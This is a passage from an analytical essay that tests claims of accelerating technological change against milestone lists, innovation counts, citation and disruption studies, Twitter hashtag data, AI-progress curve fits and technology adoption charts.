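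From the Renaissance on, the intervals between the new milestones are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. They are still getting shorter, though less quickly than before. The decline that Modis expects is not in the data yet and depends on his forecast that the next milestone will come in about 2050, perhaps as a group of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. If something comparable to AI arrives in 2033 instead, his formula will assign AI nearly three times as much change as the internet, and the peak will disappear.

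Modis reports that the bell curve accounts for 98 percent of the variation in his 13 measured values. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the 13 are less than a tenth of the largest. The last few points therefore largely determine the fit, and the curve has three constants that can be adjusted to match them. Modis also says that the six latest milestones heavily influence the result.

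For evidence from outside the list, he turns to world population. He estimates that its yearly increase peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity. That is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He accepts that this does not prove a causal link. The peaks of any two single-humped curves will line up if one curve is shifted far enough.

### Seven to fourteen times

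Modis also estimates how much growth remains in a trend that still looks exponential. When an S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early part is higher than the curve by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 percent of the ceiling, the difference is 15 percent, which Modis thinks most people would accept as significant. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most about 13 percent of its ceiling and can grow to at least seven times its present level.

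For the upper limit, Modis argues that a process cannot seriously affect society before it has completed roughly a tenth of its growth. His main example is US oil production. By the early 1930s, cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, and cumulative oil production had reached 7 percent of the ceiling he fitted, so the ceiling was 14 times higher. He estimates that world population was at 8 percent of its ceiling when its explosion began. He concludes that if Kurzweil's "knee" means the point where an exponential trend starts to affect society seriously, the trend will grow only another 7 to 14 times.

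The lower figure follows from the formula for the S-curve, but the upper one is a generalisation from a few cases, and computing has already exceeded it. Computing power per dollar grew thousands of times over between 2005 and 2023. Modis chose a narrower trend, the number of transistors on a microprocessor, and expected at most three more doublings, but even that trend exceeded his limit. The Intel chip he used for 2012 has 3.1 billion transistors, so three doublings would give 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, from 2021, has 57 billion.

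Modis also forecast internet use, and his figures were too low. He wrote that it had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 percent of the population and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. Elsewhere he expected it to grow from 18 to 33 percent in ten years and then stop for a while. By 2024 more than 90 percent of Americans and EU residents were online, as were nearly two thirds of people elsewhere. Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth in countries such as China and India, but only after a lull, which never came.

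He also expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, because an S-curve fitted past output three times better than an exponential. The economy grew slightly faster in the following decade than in the one before, which included the financial crisis, so this curve also predicted poorly despite fitting the past well.

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that most of these examples have nothing to do with his thesis. He argues that the number of people doing anything must level off, and that economic output is not an information technology. He is concerned with calculations per second per dollar, where he says a new S-curve has replaced the old one each time.

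Modis had anticipated this, arguing that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Modis adds that each wave gets shorter near the overall ceiling. A worker who loads computers onto lorries and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could infer that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Yet when Modis analyses his list of milestones, he takes shorter gaps between them to mean more change.

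Kurzweil called the larger S-curve irrelevant and calculated that performance per dollar can still improve by a factor of trillions before it reaches physical limits. Modis is right that a chain of S-curves can have a ceiling, but his examples don't show that the ceiling on performance per dollar is near. His examples have known limits, since there are only so many stable elements and only so many places in Italy that need a railway. Where no such limit is known, the fitted ceiling depends heavily on the period chosen. Modis's S-curve for world population since 1950 approaches a ceiling not far above 9 billion, but when he fits the same kind of curve to the last two thousand years, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion.

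In his reply, Kurzweil defends the computing data but does not address the forecasts based on the milestone list. The omission is telling because he had used Modis's milestones to argue that evolution and technology as a whole were accelerating. Vernor Vinge, who also replied, thought the critical question was how much computing and what software superhuman intelligence requires, which a list of past milestones cannot answer.

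### Huebner's peak in 1873

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, concluded in 2005 that innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and had been falling ever since, as Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting*. He took about 7,200 important innovations since the end of the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. He projected a technological dead end by the middle of this century. He also looked at US patents per head, which peaked in 1915, halved by 1985 and recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999.

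The patent evidence for a decline has not held up. John Smart, who heads a foundation that studies accelerating change, pointed out that newer figures had already reached 95 percent of the 1915 level. Even if only half of the 390,000 US patents granted in 2019 went to Americans, they received about one and a half times as many per head as in 1915. Legal changes caused part of this rise, so patent counts are also a poor measure of decline.

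Smart also objected to the list, because a history of major inventions may count the car once and leave out the technology that makes a Toyota Prius very different from a Ford Model T. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, however, a researcher named Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. That makes it less likely that one compiler's taste produced the pattern. But Murray's survey ends in 1950, so it cannot confirm a later decline, and two historians can easily share the same habits of selection.

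Dividing the number of innovations per year by world population gives a rate per person. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, takes the point to be that people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of humanity. This matters for forecasts, because the supply of innovations may fall once population stops growing. But a falling rate per person does not show that change has slowed. World population rose from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.1 billion in 2000, so even if innovations per person had halved, the total per year would have more than doubled. A person who reads the news or goes to hospital benefits from the total.

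Much of the population growth also took place in countries with few laboratories. Each additional child there lowered Huebner's ratio, even if existing inventors remained as productive as before.

### 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues compiled a much larger list in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, a July 2026 paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. They used language models to extract innovations from the English Wikipedia, starting with all articles tagged as science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A model read each article's title and short description and kept the article if it described a new device, method, process or system. Its instructions excluded people, places, scientific theories and minor product versions, so the iPhone counts but the iPhone 13 does not.

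A second round of questions established when and where each innovation first worked, who was responsible and what it was for. After removing duplicates and things that had never worked, the economists had 54,079 innovations, dating from about five million years ago (a hunting weapon) to the end of 1999. Here, a change counts as significant if it has its own Wikipedia article and passes the filter. This threshold is far lower than Modis's, which only 14 events in human history met.

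The total number of innovations rises sharply from the eighteenth century onwards. The number per head of world population also rises, then levels off in the second half of the twentieth century. For the world as a whole, this contradicts Huebner's claim that the rate peaked in 1873. Britain fits his description better, because it had an extraordinarily high rate during and after the first Industrial Revolution and has stagnated since. The rate in Germany and France fell after the Second World War, while the American rate has climbed for two centuries. One or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people have usually produced half of its innovations.

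If innovations per head stayed flat, the number of innovations grew as fast as the world population, which rose from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 6 billion in 1999, doubling about every 39 years. By this rough estimate, change was still speeding up at the end of the century, but at about a quarter of the pace that Kurzweil gives for the paradigm shift rate.

The count is a poor measure of how fast people's lives were changing. Between 1950 and 2000, income per head rose about elevenfold in Japan and about sixfold in China, although neither country produced many innovations per head. Life in both countries changed very rapidly, mainly because people adopted others' inventions.

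Buera and colleagues compared their data with patents and found that countries with many patents per head also tend to have many Wikipedia innovations per head. This supports their conclusions about geography but does not test whether Wikipedia covers 1900 as thoroughly as 1990, the question that matters for acceleration. They stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet have caught up with more recent innovations, so their list does not cover the years since Kurzweil published his theory.

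### How attention distorts the lists

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noted that the gaps between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within the next few decades. He then asked whether this was just a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

Better memory of recent events could produce the whole pattern by itself. Suppose one great event happened in every century for the last 41,000 years, for a total of 410 events at a steady pace. Someone who has room to list only ten might choose events from about 80, 160 and 320 years ago, and keep doubling back to the beginning. Going forward in time, each gap on the list is half the one before, and the dates converge on the day the list was written.

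If memory is responsible, the apparent singularity should move with the date of the list, and there is some sign that it does. In 1909, Henry Adams wrote that thought would reach its limit in 1921. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list independently of Kurzweil, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits it with a curve that reaches infinity around 2027. The article treats the close fit as evidence of a real regularity in the growth of complexity. But people who compile lists at about the same time tend to remember the same things, so independent lists can share the same illusion. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* also describes a hyperbolic trend in the rate of change and argues that it will not continue, just as the hyperbolic trend in population did not.

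Modis raised the problem himself in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. He conceded that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. By 2025 he was more confident, arguing that events of the highest importance should survive in memory and that his forecasts depend mainly on the centuries since the Renaissance, which historians know well. This is a reasonable defence of the printing press and the steam engine, but it works less well for the latest entry, now "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media", which is too recent to show whether it will be remembered.

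Attention can also hide real acceleration. Because a book has limited space, an editor who gives every decade about the same number of pages will list about the same number of inventions in each. If Huebner's source had treated the years after 1873 this way, population growth alone would have reduced his ratio by 77 percent by 2000, however many inventions there really were.

Historians also choose which kinds of invention to follow. *Invention*, a chapter of David Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old*, argues that histories cover only some of the technologies that later succeeded, and concentrate on those that seemed most modern. Edgerton repeats a Soviet joke about an inventor who offers a ministry a new buttonhole machine and learns that nobody needs one in the age of Sputnik. General Motors and Ford spent more on research and development than any other companies at the end of the twentieth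 century, but few lists of recent milestones include anything they invented.

People also take time to recognise milestones. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, and biologists took it up only in 1900. Modis believes people recognise most milestones immediately, as they did with the internet and AI. But in 2012 he wrote that there was still no obvious candidate for the next milestone. That year, researchers first demonstrated gene editing with CRISPR, and a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a margin that helped start the present AI boom.

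A simple calculation shows how much this delay could matter. Suppose the true number of important inventions per year doubles every 20 years and has reached 100 when someone compiles a list. Suppose also that recognition takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of coming in any year.

| Years before the list | Important inventions that year | Share recognised so far | Number on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
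| 50 | 18 | 81% | 14 |
| 25 | 42 | 57% | 24 |
| 10 | 71 | 28% | 20 |
| 5 | 84 | 15% | 13 |

The list shows invention peaking about 20 years ago and then declining, while the true number keeps doubling. On the same assumption, Wikipedia would by now include 92 percent of the important inventions of 1949 but only 59 percent of those of 1999. That difference would be enough to hide an increase of more than 50 percent in innovations per person, so the levelling off that Buera and colleagues found may not be real. But the delay in recognition may not outweigh Wikipedia's heavier coverage of recent things, which raises the count for recent years.

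Comparing lists made equally long after the periods they cover would largely avoid both distortions, but none of these studies does so. A researcher could, for example, compare what people in 1925 considered the great inventions of 1875 to 1900 with what people in 2025 considered those of 1975 to 2000, using the same rules and no limit on length.

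## Measurements of attention as output grows

Citations, searches and social media posts show what held people's attention at the time more directly than lists of milestones, which show what people remembered later. In this section, the pace of change means the number of papers, results or topics per year that reach a stated level of attention or importance. The output competing for that attention has grown exponentially for centuries in science and very quickly in recent decades on the internet.

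### Papers and important results

The historian Derek de Solla Price measured the growth of science. In an early study of one branch of mathematics, he found that the number of papers had grown exponentially from about 1760 to 1880. His book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) extended the pattern to science as a whole. According to Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price found that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. According to the foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, scientists, papers and resources grew about a hundred-thousandfold in three centuries, which is a doubling every 18 years.

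Price expected the growth of science to follow an S-curve, because science could not keep taking a larger share of people and money forever. Growth in papers, at least, has not levelled off yet. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, found that publications were still growing exponentially. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) puts the long-run rate at 4.1 percent a year, a doubling every 17 years.

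A hundred times as many papers need not contain a hundred times as many important results. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains. A review of his book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives part of the reasoning. A new piece of information matters in proportion to how much it adds to what people already have, so the tenth paper on a subject matters far more than the ten-thousandth. If I is the amount of information, K the amount of knowledge and c a constant, then

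dK = c × dI/I, which gives K = c ln I.

Now let information grow exponentially, so that I = I₀e^(kt). The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line:

K = c ln I₀ + ckt.

Knowledge rises by the same amount, ck, every year. If the number of papers doubles every 15 years, scientists publish about a hundred times as many after a century, but important results arrive no faster. If the number of papers stopped growing exponentially, important results would arrive more and more slowly.

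Another of Rescher's arguments leads to a square-root law instead of a logarithmic one. The reviewer explains that n concepts can form about n² pairs, so the amount of information grows with the square of the number of concepts. People then need four times as much information to double their knowledge, whereas under the logarithmic law they have to square it, going from a thousand papers to a million. Under the square-root law, exponential growth in papers still produces exponential growth in knowledge, at about half the percentage rate. If the number of papers doubles every 17 years, knowledge doubles every 34 or 35.

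Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The law fitted reasonably well except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square root fitted better. Growth was slower the higher the standard of quality for the work he counted, but counts of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed no diminishing returns.

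The reviewer doubts anyone can measure importance well enough to settle this. Rescher relies partly on citations, but researchers may cite a bad paper many times to refute it. He also treats progress as increasing complexity, but a new theory such as electromagnetism can remove old complications.

Even if the logarithmic law is right, it could have a cause other than limited attention. In Jones's model of recipes, which doesn't limit anyone's time, the best of K recipes scores about ln K because good recipes are rare. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses logarithmic returns to explain why each doubling of a product's output tends to cut its cost by a fixed percentage. In his account, each doubling of experience brings roughly the same number of breakthroughs, and each breakthrough multiplies the effect of the earlier ones. A steady flow of discoveries can then produce exponential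 improvement, as in Kortum's growth model, so Rescher's law is consistent with Kurzweil's chart of computing power per dollar.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached Rescher's conclusion in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, using 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million US patents. They calculated an index of how much structure the citation network contains. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose almost linearly, with changes of slope around major breakthroughs. They found the same pattern within individual disciplines.

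This is weaker support than it appears, because the index is logarithmic. It subtracts one entropy from another, and the entropy of a distribution over n papers is at most log₂ n. For 213 million papers the index cannot exceed 28, and this ceiling rises by only one each time the number of papers doubles. So the index could not have kept growing exponentially, regardless of what scientists discovered.

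In a separate check that does not use the index, Kang and colleagues looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof. But the average time can stay the same while the number of proofs per year grows, for example if twice as many mathematicians pose and prove twice as many conjectures.

### Goetz's estimate of what AI could extract

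In *Information theory and FOOM* (2009), Phil Goetz used Rescher's law to think about AI. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in machine intelligence.) He estimated that the raw output of science, measured by the number of scientists, degrees, journals or articles, or by money, had doubled every 10 to 15 years. By his estimate, important knowledge had doubled only every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940, if it grew exponentially at all. He judged importance by citations, mentions in histories of science and perceived social change.

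Goetz's estimates fit a power law better than a logarithm, with important knowledge proportional to raw output raised to a power between 0.1 and 0.3. If important knowledge doubles every 50 to 100 years, it grows between 11-fold and 110-fold in 340 years, and its yearly increase grows by the same factor. Under Rescher's logarithmic law, the yearly increase would not have grown. Goetz allowed for this by placing the true relationship somewhere between logarithmic and proportional. If his doubling times are right, important change was speeding up, but three to ten times more slowly than output.

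Goetz then compared science with evolution. At least 64 percent of protein domains, the modules that make up proteins, seem to be at least about two billion years old. Evolution has added new ones slowly since then, yet it produced intelligent animals only recently. Goetz wrote that 51 percent of the information in human DNA would be enough to build a bacterium at best, while 95 to 99 percent would be enough to build a chimpanzee. He concluded that evolution gets increasing returns from information while scientists get diminishing ones. If an AI could use existing scientific information as efficiently as evolution uses genes, it might make vastly more discoveries from it than people have. Goetz expressed the difference as a tower of exponentials.

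He called some of his own assumptions "irresponsible" and identified the analogy between producing intelligence and producing knowledge as the weak point. Evolution produces better brains through billions of new trials of organisms in their surroundings, not by drawing conclusions from a fixed stock of data. Readers also criticized his biology. One argued that counting domains leaves out much of the information about how to survive, which lies in which proteins an organism makes and when. Another pointed out that biologists are most likely to have found the widespread domains, which also tend to be old, so the slowdown may be partly an illusion. A third asked why science might not simply be near the top of an S-curve, in which case an AI would face the same ceiling.

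The towers of exponentials are useless as an estimate, but Goetz's more modest claim, that the existing literature implies many results nobody has noticed, does not depend on them. If scientists get logarithmic returns because they cannot read and combine everything they publish, Rescher's law reflects a limit of human readers that machines could overcome. Faster reading will help much less if the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

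### Larger fields, older favourites

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs that readers are the bottleneck. They proposed that a large volume of papers harms new ideas in two ways. First, overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each paper on its merits and place it by its relation to famous papers they already know. Authors then tie their work to those famous papers, which collect still more citations. Second, new ideas interfere with one another. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single one can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides disrupt one another and none spreads far.

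To test this, they analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. They treated each of the database's 241 subjects as a field. To measure turnover, they compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking of those papers the next year. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and a correlation near 0 means the two years' orders are almost unrelated. The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

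Citations also became more concentrated. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the bottom half's share had fallen from 44 percent to just over 20 percent. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer each year.

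Successful papers also rose faster in larger fields. Papers published in 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1 percent of a small field typically took nine years to get there. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, successful papers took less than a year. A paper that gathers readers slowly apparently has little chance of reaching the top of a very large field.

These patterns fit the theory, but turnover in the rankings is an imperfect test of it. Small fields have fewer citations, so chance reshuffles their rankings more. Suppose two papers average 10 and 12 citations a year. The weaker one will come out ahead by luck in about three years out of ten. If they average 1,000 and 1,200, this will practically never happen. Some of the stability in large fields may therefore just reflect less noise.

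Large fields also tend to be older. In the paper's *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans separate the effect of size from the effects of time and of permanent differences between fields. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw comparison between small and large fields implies a rise of about 0.25, so the controls remove well over half of the apparent effect, though what remains is still statistically clear. Chu and Evans also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same person cites the most famous papers slightly more often when the field is larger. A new generation with different habits cannot explain this, so it supports the idea that overload changes how people read.

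A field's most-cited papers can stay the same even as its ideas change. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has held first place since 1982. It describes how to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Researchers still use and cite the method, but the field around it has changed enormously, as Chu and Evans acknowledge.

Progress may also happen in groups much smaller than Chu and Evans's 241 subjects. Price (1965) found that papers at the research front form clumps, each the work of roughly 100 authors who mostly cite one another. If a field grows tenfold by splitting into ten times as many groups, each group can follow its own new ideas as easily as before. Only the few papers that all the groups share, often methods papers, will then dominate the field's overall ranking. Chu and Evans reply that their subjects match the way journals and university departments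 divide science, but that testing at a finer level would need better ways of sorting papers.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

Chu and Evans also measured how far new papers displaced older work. Take all the later papers that cite a given paper or anything in its reference list. Let a be the number that cite only the paper itself, b the number that cite both the paper and something it relied on, and c the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is

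D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

D is close to 1 if later researchers cite a paper but not its predecessors, and negative if they nearly always cite them together. The table gives the predicted shares for fields of different sizes and the number of papers each share implies. "Highly disruptive" papers are those with scores in the top 5 percent.

| New papers in the field per year | Papers with D above zero | Highly disruptive papers |
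|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% (490) | 8.8% (88) |
| 10,000 | 27% (2,700) | 3.6% (360) |
| 100,000 | 13% (13,000) | 0.6% (600) |

Chu and Evans stress the falling percentage of highly disruptive papers, but the number of such papers rises as a field grows. A field a hundred times larger produces about seven times as many a year, though the second tenfold increase in size adds only two thirds to their number. If the theory of overloaded readers is right, publishing more papers still brings more significant ones, but the number of papers to read for each significant one rises steeply.

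In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk brought this finding into a wider debate with a study in Nature of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that the average disruption score fell steeply over several decades. The number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant, as Rescher's law predicts.

Critics replied that the score can fall without any change in science. Reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite something from the list and so increases b and c. The score is also wrong when a database is missing a paper's reference list, because b and c are then both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that such records are more common among older papers and account for most of the decline. Park and colleagues answered that a decline remains after they adjust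 for these records. Chu and Evans used the same kind of score, so their disruption results share these weaknesses, but their results on turnover and concentration do not depend on the score.

Kang and colleagues, who include Funk, think each paper adds less than papers used to, but that science as a whole keeps advancing steadily. In their data, 9 percent of publications account for 91 percent of the index. If most papers add almost nothing, a researcher who could identify that 9 percent in advance would need to read very little. Nobody can do that reliably, so somebody still has to evaluate the rest.

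### Fifty places for hashtags

Public attention shifts much faster than scientific attention. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, examined 43 billion tweets and recorded the 50 most-used hashtags in every hour. A hashtag that made the list spent an average of 17.5 hours on it during 2013 and 11.9 hours during 2016.

Those averages are the total hours available divided by the number of hashtags. Fifty places for 8,760 hours make 438,000 hours a year, shared by 25,031 different hashtags in 2013 and 36,703 in 2016. Because the number of places was fixed, the shorter average stay and the larger number of hashtags measure the same change. In the formula for the relative cap, 1/(s × d), the time d fell by about a third, so the number of topics that could pass through rose by nearly half.

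Hashtags also rose and fell more steeply, while their average peak stayed about the same. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar acceleration in a century of phrases from books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments. Among hashtags, the acceleration was weaker for less popular ones, so the finding applies mainly to the most popular topics.

They explain the pattern with a model in which topics compete for a limited supply of attention, much as animal species compete for food. Let L be the volume of posts about one topic and Y the volume that people have recently seen about it. Then

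dL/dt = rL × (1 − rY/K − c × the volume of all other topics).

r is how fast people produce and consume posts, K sets how much of one topic they can take before they lose interest, and c is how strongly topics compete. A new topic grows because people imitate one another, then becomes boring as Y builds up, and other topics replace it.

For a single topic with no rivals and an audience that never forgets, the equation has an exact solution. The peak is K/2 for any r, and the total volume over the topic's life is 2K/r. If people produce and consume posts twice as fast, the topic reaches the same peak but lasts half as long and receives half the total volume. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues simulated the full version with 300 competing topics. By raising only r, from 9 to 12, they reproduced the steeper rises and falls and the stable peaks seen on Twitter. This makes faster communication a plausible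 cause but does not rule out others, such as changes in how Twitter chose which posts to show.

The number of topics can therefore grow even if total attention stays fixed. If each hashtag held its place for only one hour, 438,000 could pass through the top 50 in a year. This weakens any argument for a cap on how many things the public can notice. It does much less to weaken the argument for a cap on how many things people can understand and adapt to, because hashtag counts do not measure understanding or adaptation, which are slower.

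The data also don't show how deeply people thought about each topic. The model predicts that each topic gets less attention in total as communication speeds up. But the number of tweets with top hashtags doubled, from two million a week in late 2013 to four million by the end of 2016, while the number of hashtags rose by less than half. The average top hashtag probably received more tweets, in fewer hours. Tweets are output, though, and a reader with the same free time as before can get through twice as many only by skimming. Lorenz-Spreen told the Bernstein Network, a German research organisation, that the data support only a narrowing of the collective attention span. An individual may still follow a single subject for years.

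Two of the datasets, citations of physics papers and visits to Wikipedia articles, showed almost no acceleration. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that popularity matters less where people are looking for knowledge. Chu and Evans found that in the largest scientific fields, the most-cited papers remain the most cited for longer. More new material seems to speed up turnover on Twitter and slow it down in science. This may be because people tire of a hashtag they see everywhere, while scientists who are short of time have more reason to rely on well-known papers.

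### A singularity on a Tuesday

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking analysis from early 2026, Cam Pedersen claims to have found runaway growth in attention itself. Pedersen checked whether any of five measures of AI progress were heading for infinity at a finite date: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models; the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot; and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour posted in the previous twelve months on arXiv, a server for research papers.

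To each series he fitted a hyperbola,

y = k/(T − t) + c,

where T is the date at which y becomes infinite. He tried many values of T and checked how well the best curve for each one matched the data. As T moves far into the future, the hyperbola flattens into a straight line. Pedersen therefore reasoned that a series with a real singularity should fit best at some finite T, while any other series should fit better and better as T recedes.

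Of Pedersen's measures, only the number of papers about emergence gave a best-fit date, a Tuesday in 2034. He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating towards infinity. After a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and reran the analysis. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because it depended only on the paper counts.

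Pedersen's test cannot support that conclusion, because it compares a hyperbola only with a straight line. Exponential growth also curves upwards and passes the test, even though it is finite at every date. For a series that doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), his method gives a hyperbola with a singularity about a year and a half after the last figure. That curve accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation, compared with 82 percent for a straight line. The papers about emergence may have been growing exponentially, like many other things in AI.

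The finding that capability grew in a straight line is no better supported, because the measures behind it could hardly have shown acceleration if there was any. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, which turns exponential growth into a line. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, and the best models had already passed 90. The Copilot series had two points, so a line and a hyperbola both fit it perfectly.

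Other measures of capability do show acceleration. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* argues that this length is on course to become infinite at a finite date. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than*, finds a serious error in that analysis and defends an ordinary exponential. Under either model, the length was increasing by more each year, which contradicts Pedersen's view that machines progress steadily while humans accelerate.

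A count of papers is also a doubtful measure of attention. Pedersen does not mention adjusting for the growth of arXiv, where submissions of all kinds were rising quickly. If papers about emergence and AI papers overall both doubled, the subject's share of researchers' attention stayed the same. Fashion can also raise the count, since authors who once called a behaviour surprising may now call it emergent. The count does not measure how many people read the papers.

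## How quickly people take up new technologies

A paper or a hashtag can attract attention without changing what anyone does. Adoption data are a closer measure of adaptation because they include only people who have bought a technology or started to use it. Pace here means the time a technology takes to reach a stated share of people, households or countries. If society's ability to adapt limits technological change, as Hanson argues, adoption times should eventually stop falling, and technologies that arrive together should slow one another down. A popular chart, however, seems to show each invention spreading faster than the last.

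### A quarter of America

The chart shows how many years it took for a quarter of Americans to have each invention. *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014) traces The Economist's version to data on the website of *The Singularity Is Near*. *The Economy at Light Speed* (Cox and Alm, 1996), published for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, had an early version. The table gives Cox and Alm's figures, and its last column shows the number of years from each starting date to 1996.

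| Invention | Starting year | Years to reach a quarter | Years available by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 | 123 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 120 |
| Car | 1886 | 55 | 110 |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | 64 | 93 |
| Radio | 1906 | 22 | 90 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 70 |
| Video recorder | 1952 | 34 | 44 |
| Microwave oven | 1953 | 30 | 43 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 21 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 13 |
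| Internet | 1991 | 7 | 5 |

Kurzweil (2006) uses adoption times as evidence that the paradigm shift rate is accelerating, and calls the trend "better than exponential". But adoption times fell from 35 years for the telephone to seven for the internet, which came 115 years later, so they halved about every 50 years. That is far slower than Kurzweil's rate, a doubling of the pace every decade. Only the last few inventions come close to it. From the personal computer to the internet, adoption times halved about every 13 years.

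Those last points are also the least reliable, because an invention could appear on the chart only once a quarter of Americans had it. In 1996, an invention from 1983 could have an adoption time of at most 13 years, which is the mobile phone's figure. Any invention of the 1980s that had not yet reached a quarter of Americans was missing. The internet's seven years ran until 1998, so Cox and Alm must have projected that figure. Part of the downward slope is therefore unavoidable, as it was in Kurzweil's chart of milestones.

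Whether adoption appears to speed up also depends on which products are included. In the full list, cars and aeroplanes spread more slowly than the telephone, and video recorders and microwave ovens more slowly than radio. Kurzweil describes his chart as one of communication technologies, which leaves out cars, aeroplanes and ovens. To explain the slow spread of video recorders and microwaves, Cox and Alm point out that fewer than 1 percent of households had either in 1971, when the microprocessor appeared, and a quarter had both 15 years later. The microprocessor may well be why they took off, but counting from 1971 changes the start date only for two products that don't fit the trend.

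Cox and Alm also use several measures. For most products they count households, but they compare mobile phones with the number of registered cars, and air travel with the miles people flew in 1996. If Americans fly more in later years, comparing with one of those years would give a later date for the adoption of the aeroplane. The figure of 55 years for the car to reach a quarter looks wrong even by its own measure, vehicles per person aged 16 or over. By 1926 Americans had registered 22 million motor vehicles, and about 80 million Americans were aged 16 or over, so the car had passed a quarter within about 40 years.

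### When to start the clock

The chart measures the adoption of radio and the video recorder from decades before households could buy them, but that of the mobile phone from the opening of the first commercial service. *Regarding the graph of technological adoption* (2008) lists rough years in which several products became available. The next table uses those years, along with 1973 for the mobile phone, the year of the first handheld model, and 1969 for the internet, the year of the research network it grew from. It keeps Cox and Alm's dates for when each product reached a quarter of Americans.

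| Product | Years from invention or first prototype | Years from general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 22 (from 1906) | 6 (from 1922) |
| Video recorder | 34 (from 1952) | 7 (from 1979) |
| Microwave oven | 30 (from 1953) | 11 (from 1972) |
| Internet | 29 (from 1969) | 7 (from 1991) |
| Mobile phone | 23 (from 1973) | 13 (from 1983) |

The acceleration disappears when every product has the same kind of starting date. Five products are too few to prove that adoption never sped up, but they show that the famous trend depends heavily on the choice of starting dates.

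Another way to avoid the problem is to start counting when 10 percent of households have the product, rather than when it was invented. *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012) does this and finds that the video recorder went from 10 to 50 percent in two years. Radio and the microwave took five years, colour television and the mobile phone six, the internet seven and the computer eleven. The stove, the washing machine, the telephone and the dishwasher were the slowest, each taking more than 30 years, and the dishwasher had still not reached 50 percent when the internet arrived.

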